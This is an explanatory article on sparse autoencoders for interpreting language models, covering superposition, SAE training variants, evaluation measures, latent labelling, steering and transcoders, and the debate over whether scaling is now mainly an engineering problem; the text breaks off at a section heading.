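# Sparse autoencoders in language-model interpretability, and whether the field has become an engineering problem

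## What sparse autoencoders are for, and what the argument is about

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active items. People can often name these items, for example "legal language" or "Hebrew text". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs by examining and altering their internal parts. In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science", and researchers have disagreed about this since.

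### Inside a language model

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. How well it does this depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Large models have billions or even trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers start with random values and an algorithm adjusts them after each of trillions of predictions to make the right answer slightly more likely. Because the parameters are set this way, no one designs the procedure that the finished model follows.

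Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each token's list separately. Each part reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in, so the list at any point is the starting list plus every addition made so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and it is central to the account of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In Pythia-70M, a small model popular with researchers, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

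An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and much of what follows is about the directions of these arrows.

The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what one neuron means. It makes much less sense to ask this about one number in the residual stream, because an engineer could scramble the stream's coordinates, adjust every layer to unscramble them when it reads them, and leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

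Researchers can record all of these numbers and also change them while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment using sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and the model has to predict who Alice hands a snack to. The answer should be "Bob". The researchers also ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved part of its internal activity, and inserted that part into the run about Bob. If the prediction moves towards "Vanessa", the inserted part carries information about who receives the snack. Experiments like this can show that a part matters, but to explain a whole mechanism, researchers need parts they can understand individually.

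### Neurons with several jobs

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret, although they are the obvious parts of a model to study. Some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers studied a deliberately tiny transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons, in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, a single neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees the transformer neuron fire can't tell which of its four triggers is present, and switching it off to suppress Korean may also impair the model's handling of citations.

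In an attempt to label all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the later model GPT-4 wrote short explanations of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these explanations captured more than half of the variation in only 5,203 neurons, or under two percent. This may partly reflect GPT-4's limitations, since language models of that generation sometimes missed patterns involving the next or previous token.

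Polysemanticity could have more than one cause. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the 512-neuron model, works through a case with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text is always in one of four equally likely situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. The model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token.

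- If the neuron fires only in A, the model is certain in A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours neurons that respond to two unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build models whose neurons would each respond to only one feature from the start, and even tried allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic, and the researchers abandoned the approach.

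### Three arrows in a plane

A different explanation, the superposition hypothesis, shaped the field. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A feature is a concept or property that the model itself represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. In early systems that turned words into lists of numbers, taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen".

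A network can represent three features with only two numbers, even though a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the plane, with the three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. The network records a feature by adding its arrow to the activation, and checks for a feature by measuring how far the activation reaches along that feature's arrow.

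Suppose only the first feature is present. The reading along its own arrow is 1, and the reading along each of the other two is −½. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, giving 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so after ReLU both features show up at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

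The scheme works as long as the features rarely coincide. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, two or more will coincide on about three tokens in ten thousand. The network can therefore represent a third feature with only an occasional error. In spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it can represent many more extra features this way, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

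In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks learn this arrangement on their own. They trained very small networks to represent artificial features in fewer dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were nearly always active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to represent the others too. Five equally important features, each active five percent of the time, were arranged as a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions.

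This proves that superposition can happen in networks whose features the experimenters had put there. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real models. Many researchers nonetheless treated the hypothesis as the best explanation of why neurons were hard to interpret. Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-model paper, recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's top open problem.

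### From the visual cortex to language models

If the hypothesis is right, a neuron is the wrong thing to look at, because it is only one axis of the space and many feature arrows point partly along it. At least four arrows would point partly along the axis of the neuron that responds to citations and Korean. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, write that researchers also gave up on neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

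So researchers went looking for the arrows. Bricken and colleagues write the activation **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a fixed offset, each **d** is a direction and each *f* is the strength of that direction on the current token. There are more unknown strengths than there are numbers in **x**, so even with the directions in hand the equation has endlessly many solutions. What rescues it is sparsity, the assumption that nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. Mathematicians had studied this kind of problem for decades under the names compressed sensing and dictionary learning, the "dictionary" being the full set of directions.

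The method comes partly from neuroscience. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparsity alone could explain this. They cut small patches out of ten photographs of natural scenes and trained an algorithm to rebuild the patches from 192 learned patterns. They penalized it for errors in the rebuilt patch and for using many patterns at once. Nothing in the algorithm specified edges, yet most of the patterns it learned were short, slanted edges much like those the cells respond to. A year later Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, concentrated on dictionaries with more patterns than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires.

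Researchers later applied the method to language, first splitting up the fixed lists of numbers that stood for words, so that "apple" became a mixture of fruit, dessert, mobile technology and other elements. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, then applied it to BERT, a 12-layer transformer from Google, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. One direction in their dictionary represented "left" in the sense of "departed". By layer 4, its strength alone separated the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for a BERT model tuned to tag parts of speech. The test covered only one well-chosen word, but the dictionary had learned the distinction without any labels.

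Yun and colleagues had to solve a small optimisation problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder estimates all the strengths in one quick pass, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also preferred it because a very powerful solver might recover information that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should have similar abilities.

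The first trial after the toy-model paper appeared in late 2022 in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. The team built artificial activations from known directions and was slightly surprised that an SAE recovered them. The results on a small language model looked different enough that the team couldn't tell whether the method had worked. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two Pythia models. The learned directions scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the stream's own coordinates and several standard ways of decomposing data, although the advantage had almost vanished by the final layer. A few weeks later Bricken and colleagues published their analysis of the 512 neurons, which they had broken down into 4,096 latents. This report uses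 "latents" for the units of an SAE. A human rater who did not know which were which found the latents far easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Two meanings of "engineering"

That success on a tiny model is where the argument begins, and the word "engineering" has confused it from the start.

In one sense, "engineering" means building the infrastructure that large experiments need, including data pipelines, distributed training and viewing tools. Even the one-layer model required 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, or about eight terabytes at two bytes a number. In May 2024 Anthropic reported tens of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes the work behind such an increase in scale. An SAE for a small model fits on one graphics processor, but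 engineers have to split an SAE for a commercial model across many and decide which parameters go where, a difficulty that *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* singles out. This work was continuing in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire published a guide to collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

In its other sense, "engineering" means judging a method by whether it works in practice. For interpretability, this means asking whether a method helps anyone find a flaw in a model or remove an unwanted behaviour, and whether a method needing fewer resources would have done as well. Casper applied this standard in *EIS XIII* (2024), a post in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, when he wondered how far, if at all, Anthropic's interpretability agenda was practical safety work.

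The two senses can conflict. A laboratory can build excellent infrastructure for a method that never beats a simple alternative, while a student with one graphics processor can test whether a method is useful in practice. Someone who says "this is an engineering problem" may mean that the science is sound and ready to scale, or that it has yet to prove useful.

Researchers disagree about what limits the field now, and most of them lean towards one of four views:

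- The method works in principle, and the main obstacle is building the infrastructure to apply it to the largest models.
- The basic concepts are still unsettled, above all what a feature is, and larger experiments cannot settle them.
- Practical tasks should decide, so a method deserves further investment if it solves real problems better than simpler tools do.
- Neurons can be read directly, because, as Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026, the field misread the evidence for superposition.

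## How a sparse autoencoder finds features in a language model

These four views are all judgements of the same procedure. Training the SAE produces directions without names, and the model may not use them, so the researcher then has to label and test them.

### Choosing a layer and recording activations

An ordinary SAE covers one place in one model. Bricken and colleagues chose the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer. In deeper models, researchers often choose the residual stream and must also pick a depth. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the network. They expected to find many features there and wanted to avoid the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token.

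The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the layer's depth in the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared latents throughout Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the words in the model's vocabulary. In the early layers, many latents matched particular input tokens, and almost none matched particular output tokens. By the final layer, more than half matched output tokens.

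The researcher then runs the model on a large body of text and saves the activations. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages in the Pile, a public text collection, which gave them 10 billion activations. They shuffled these before training because neighbouring tokens usually share a language and a subject. Without shuffling, a batch might come largely from one patent application, and that training step would fit the SAE to patents. For the largest models, shuffling the data across many machines becomes a serious engineering job.

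The amount of training data matters because many features are rare. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens to train SAEs with 4,096 latents. A concept that occurs on one token in ten million would turn up about 50 times in that data. It would turn up about 4,000 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train an SAE with 16 million latents.

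### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list of latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximate activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

- x is the activation, a list of *n* numbers, and x′ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- z is the list of *m* latents, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. ReLU ensures that none of them is negative.
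- W_enc is a table of weights with one row per latent. Each row is a direction, and multiplying it by an activation measures how far the activation reaches along that direction.
- b_enc holds one number per latent, which raises or lowers the point at which the latent comes on.
- W_dec is a table with one column per latent. The columns are the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and together they make up the dictionary.
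- b_dec is a fixed offset, which the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end.

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called the L1 penalty. The researcher chooses λ, a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty is lowest when no latents are active, so training balances it against the squared error, which alone would allow hundreds to be active at once.

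Training could cut the penalty by nine-tenths without changing the reconstruction by making every latent ten times smaller and every decoder direction ten times longer. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. They then made a million small updates to the weights, using 8,192 activations each time.

### Three latents for two numbers

The three arrows used earlier to illustrate superposition are enough for a miniature SAE. Its activations have two numbers, its biases are all zero, and its decoder directions are

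d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, 0.866), d₃ = (−½, −0.866).

The encoder uses the same three directions.

For the activation (2, 0), the readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the latents are (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), an exact copy of the activation.

The activation d₁ + d₂, or (0.5, 0.866), contains two features, each with a strength of 1. As before, the latents are half the true strengths, (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction is half the activation, (0.25, 0.433). The squared error is 0.25² + 0.433² = 0.25.

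No choice of encoder weights can fix this for every pair. Because the three directions add up to zero, the first latent's readings on d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃ always add up to its reading on d₁ alone. If that reading is 1, as it should be, the other two can't both be 1. Adding a bias could fix this only by making the latent also activate when its feature is absent.

However, training can adapt the encoder to the pairs that occur. If d₁ sometimes appears with d₂ but never with d₃, the encoder can use (1, 0.577) for the first latent instead of (1, 0). The latent's value is then 1 when d₁ appears alone, 0 when d₂ appears alone and 1 when they appear together. This is why most SAEs allow a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. Bricken and colleagues found that where several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart than their decoder directions,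 which reduced confusion between them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who repeated their experiment on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two directions, or an angle of 60 degrees.

### Shrinkage

The example has ignored the sparsity penalty so far. Take the activation (2, 0) again, set λ to 0.2, and suppose that the first latent can have any value *z* while the others stay at zero. The loss is then

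(2 − z)² + 0.2z.

At *z* = 2 the copy is perfect, and the loss is 0.4, all of it from the penalty. At *z* = 1.9 the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.38, for a total of 0.39, which is the lowest possible loss. The best value is always the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if the true strength is less than λ/2.

Researchers call this effect shrinkage. Setting very weak latents to zero is useful because many of them are noise, but reducing the strong ones only makes the copy worse. The reduction can be much larger than five percent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with λ = 1, in which a feature with a strength of 1 comes back as ½.

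They traced the problem to the encoder's use of one number to determine both whether a latent is on and how strong it is. Their Gated SAE takes two readings along each direction, with separate scales and biases. The first determines whether the latent is on, and the second determines its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first. In tests on models with up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, although each training step took about 50 percent more computation.

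Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest readings on each token, sets the others to zero and trains on squared error alone. With *k* = 1, the miniature SAE turns (2, 0) into exactly (2, 0, 0). Researchers can also choose the number of active latents directly, instead of trying several values of λ until they get the number they want. But every token gets the same number of active latents, however much it contains. With *k* = 1, the activation d₁ + d₂ loses one of its two latents, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

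*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose that *k* is 1 and a batch contains the activations (2, 0), d₁ + d₂ and (0, 0). BatchTopK keeps the three highest readings, which are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The first activation gets one latent, the second gets two and the empty one gets none. In one of the paper's SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

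*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE a few months before BatchTopK. This SAE has thresholds from the start of training. Suppose that a latent reads 2 when its feature is present and 0.1 when it is absent, because of overlap with other features. ReLU keeps both readings. Lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces the 0.1 to zero, but it also reduces the 2 to 1.9. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, for example 0.2, sets readings below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it doesn't depend on how strong they are.

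Thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually doesn't change the loss on a given activation, so that loss can't be used to decide which way to move it. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly as the threshold moves, at a rate that depends on how many readings are close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that rate from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

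JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B better than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on two smaller models, but that JumpReLU usually did less damage to the larger one's predictions. The differences in interpretability are less clear. Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns captured more of the activity of TopK latents than of ReLU latents. *Jumping Ahead* reports that randomly chosen Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents were about equally interpretable, so the progress among these newer designs is mostly in reconstruction quality.

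The Matryoshka SAE addresses a different problem. In a large dictionary, the pressure for sparsity favours narrow latents over broad ones. A latent for commas may replace a general punctuation latent on commas, because activating one latent is sparser than activating two. Researchers call the main forms of this problem feature splitting and feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest several dictionaries inside one another. The first thousand latents, say, must reconstruct every activation by themselves, as must the first four thousand and the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of these reconstructions.

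The early latents have to be broad because later ones aren't always available to fill in what they miss. The final copy is slightly worse than an ordinary SAE's. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same latents.

### Dead latents

Large SAEs can waste much of their capacity on dead latents, which never or almost never activate. If a latent's value before the ReLU is negative for every input, the ReLU always outputs zero. Small changes to the latent's weights leave that output at zero, so ordinary training can't revive it.

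Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the latents in their tests died. They also cite an SAE from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resetting their weights. Four times during training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they picked an activation, favouring those that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and pointed the latent's decoder in that activation's direction. They pointed the encoder the same way but kept its weights small, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first and disturb the others as little as possible. Even so, the loss jumped each time they reset latents.

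Gao and colleagues use a method that runs throughout training. It trains the 512 dead latents with the highest readings to rebuild x − x′, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. Their squared error, multiplied by a small number such as 1/32, is added to the loss. This gives dead latents a training signal and adds only about 10 percent to the compute needed for training. Gao and colleagues also started each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction. With both measures, 7 percent of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, or about 1.1 million out of 16 million.

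### Measuring the copy

The simplest of the three standard measures is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 gives a person fewer latents to examine for each token.

Variance explained measures how good the copy is by comparing the SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect copy scores 100 percent, and a copy no better than the average scores zero. In the miniature SAE, if the average activation is zero, d₁ + d₂ has a squared length of 1 and its copy has a squared error of 0.25, so the copy scores 75 percent.

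The two measures pull against each other, because each additional active latent gives the SAE another direction with which to match the activation. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on two models at four levels of sparsity, and their results without the masking technique they were testing were:

| L0 | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma 2 2B |
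|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 54% |
| 40 | 77% | 59% |
| 80 | 82% | 64% |
| 160 | 88% | 70% |

Each doubling of the number of active latents added only about five percentage points to the share explained. Explaining 88 percent of Pythia's activations at this layer would require interpreting 160 latents on a typical token.

A larger dictionary eases the trade-off, but a good score on both measures doesn't prove that the dictionary is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would copy every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but reveal nothing about how the activations are built up.

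Variance explained also gives equal weight to every part of the error, although a small part of an activation may decide which token comes next. The third measure deals with this by substituting the reconstruction for the real activation while the language model runs, and checking how much worse its predictions become. Researchers often report the result as the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

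L_model is the language model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent of the gap between L_zero and L_model with their main dictionary of 4,096 latents, and 94.5 percent with one of 131,072.

These percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing the whole residual stream with zeros wrecks a model and even a poor copy does well by comparison. Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2 percent of the loss with their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. But they also calculated that with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute would. The second figure gives a much better idea of how much the copy leaves out.

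### Labelling the latents

None of these measures shows what a latent stands for. To find out, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what the passages have in common.

A latent's strongest examples can make it look more specific than it is. One latent in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98 percent where the latent was strongly active and only 25 percent where it was barely active. The human rater in their study therefore saw examples from eleven evenly spaced bands of activation strength. The median score out of 14 was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about what a typical neuron responds to.

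The rater scored 412 of these bands. Nobody could do this for 16 million latents, so researchers have another language model write the labels. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude, in two steps:

1. Claude read 49 examples for a latent and wrote an explanation. The examples covered the whole range of strengths and included random text, as well as passages in which the latent's favourite tokens appeared in other contexts.
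2. Claude then saw only the explanation and 60 new snippets of nine tokens each, and predicted how active the latent would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the 540 predictions and the real values.

Latents scored significantly better than neurons. But a high score doesn't always mean the label is right, and the choice of test snippets matters a lot. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method from OpenAI gave the label "stop" a high score because the label covered every case in which the latent fired. The method hardly penalised the label for wrongly predicting that the latent would fire on every other "stop" in the text. This kind of mistake becomes more serious as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

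Researchers can also label a latent by its effect on the output. Multiplying its decoder direction by the weights of the model's final step gives a number for each token in the vocabulary, showing how much the latent raises or lowers that token's chances. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a latent that fires on a passage about cooking starch and raises the chances of tokens such as "food" and "Foods", so two independent kinds of evidence support the same label. Bricken and colleagues tested for this agreement on a larger scale by giving Claude labels based on the input text and asking it which tokens each latent or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

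Many latents do not favour any obvious group of words in the model's output. In two Gemma 2 models, Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of latents clearly favoured a coherent set of tokens, although the share depends on the threshold they chose. Some of the others may have effects that a list of words cannot describe, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

### Testing and steering

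A label based on examples only describes when a latent is active. Researchers test whether the language model uses the latent's direction by changing the model's activations along it and observing how the output changes.

The simplest test is ablation, which means removing the latent. If latent *i* has the value zᵢ on a token, researchers subtract zᵢdᵢ from the activation and run the rest of the model. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so any difference in the output comes from removing the latent. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script.

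Liu and Deng added a control. They took latents that seemed to favour a particular output token, removed each one, and measured the effect on that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They then did the same with a control latent of matched size that was active at the same position but didn't favour a coherent set of tokens. The token-favouring latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. Removing it typically changed the logit by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

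Ablating a latent removes exactly the feature's contribution only if the latent's value matches the feature's strength. In the miniature SAE, the activation d₁ + d₂ gives the first latent a value of 0.5, although the feature's true strength is 1. Subtracting 0.5 × d₁ leaves (0, 0.866), whereas removing the whole feature would leave d₂, or (−0.5, 0.866). Half of the feature remains, so a researcher who saw only a weak effect might wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of it.

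Steering uses the same operation to change what a model writes. A researcher adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation on each token:

x_new = x + a dᵢ

A positive *a* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Pinning, or clamping, a latent means holding it at a chosen value *v* by setting *a* to v − zᵢ at each token. Bricken and colleagues gave their small model the numbers from 1 to 10, pinned the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, and had the model continue the text. For the latents they pinned this way, the output matched the labels. Gao and colleagues clamped a profanity latent in GPT-2 to negative values and got much less swearing, although the model still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

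### From single latents to circuits

Explaining how a model arrives at an answer requires knowing how latents in different layers affect one another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a method called sparse feature circuits to a Gemma model, with a separate SAE after each of the 26 layers and 425,984 latents in total. The method compares an original input with an altered version, much like the sentences about Bob and Vanessa, and estimates how much each latent contributes to the difference in the output. Only latents whose activations differ between the two inputs can receive a score, but there are still between 10,700 and 31,100 of them for each pair. The researchers add back the part of each activation that the SAE misses, so that inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's output.

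Ordinary SAEs are less suited to explaining what happens between layers. They can describe the residual stream before and after an MLP, but the MLP's neurons still do the computation in between, and the effect of a latent before the MLP on a latent after it may vary with the input.

A transcoder replaces that step. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but its task is to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. If *u* is the input and *y* the output, then

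z = ReLU(W_enc u + b_enc)

y′ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training reduces ‖y − y′‖² plus a sparsity penalty. The latents now stand for steps in the computation, and the weights show the direct connections between them. Suppose that a latent in one layer has the decoder direction (1, 0), and a latent in a later layer has the encoder direction (0.6, 0.8). When the earlier latent has a value of 2, it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later one's reading. Leaving aside the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer, the 0.6 is the same for every input.

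Models often spread one computation over several consecutive layers, and ordinary transcoders represent it as a chain of nearly identical latents. A cross-layer transcoder shortens the chain. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for that layer's MLP and each later one. Each MLP's predicted output is the sum of contributions from latents at that layer and all earlier layers. The shorter chains are easier to follow, but a cross-layer transcoder needs far more weights. For a 26-layer model, it has 351 decoder matrices (26 + 25 + … + 1), compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders.

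In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model produced one token in response to one prompt. The researchers replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder and added a correction at each layer for its errors, so that the final output matched the original model's. Attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from the others. The researchers fixed these patterns, along with the rescaling factors, at the values they had on that prompt, so that each latent's reading was a sum of contributions from the prompt, earlier latents, the corrections and the fixed biases. Each contribution became an arrow in the graph. Because there could be an enormous number of arrows, the researchers kept only those that mattered most for the chosen token, and grouped similar latents by hand.

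An attribution graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, because the attention patterns are fixed in advance. It also doesn't explain the corrections, so it explains little of an answer that depends heavily on them. The transcoder may also compute the same output as the MLPs in a different way. Researchers therefore test the graph on the original model. They suppress a latent that the graph marks as important and check whether the later latents and the answer change as predicted.

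## The view that engineering is the main obstacle

When Anthropic announced its one-layer results in October 2023, it described two obstacles. The first was scientific, because individual neurons made little sense and researchers couldn't explain a language model mechanistically without better parts to study. Anthropic thought that SAE latents could serve as those parts. The second obstacle was size, since commercial models were many times larger than the one Anthropic had taken apart. The company saw this as an engineering problem and felt, "for the first time", that it was the main difficulty.

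Bricken and colleagues argued in the paper that a large part of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind of problem the leading AI companies were good at. Those companies had already made language models far larger without abandoning the basic transformer design. If SAEs scaled as smoothly, the companies could do much of the remaining work with money and skilled programmers. The experiments of the next two years provide good evidence of what scaling required and what it produced.

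### The result that seemed ready to scale

This view depends on how convincing the small-scale result was. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, using 8 billion activations from the model's 512 neurons. The best-known evidence is the blind rating described earlier, in which the latents scored far higher than the neurons. Two other experiments addressed the concern that the latents were artifacts of the method.

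An SAE can find patterns in any structured data, so its latents might describe the text rather than the model. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever the model had learned. Many of the latents they then found responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Most of the others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. The trained model's activations evidently had a richer structure than the text alone would give them.

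In the other experiment, they trained a second transformer from different random starting values, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the closest match to each of the first model's latents. The median correlation between a latent's activity and its match's was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons in the same way. For the Arabic latent, the correlation was 0.91. This was an easy test of whether different models learn the same features, because the two transformers had the same design and training data, but the neurons still did much worse than the latents.

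There were also signs that larger dictionaries and more training data gave better results. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. More training data made latents "sharper", in the researchers' subjective judgement, and larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer ones, so there was still more to find even in this tiny model.

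Bricken and colleagues also estimated the cost of training an SAE on a large model. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 latents per neuron, the SAE would have a million latents and 20 billion weights, split evenly between its encoder and decoder. Because many features are rare, the SAE might have to be trained on a substantial fraction of the language model's training text, and could cost more than the model itself. Checking the labels thoroughly would be expensive too. Having a large language model simulate 100,000 latents on one passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at the time.

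### Shuffling 100 terabytes

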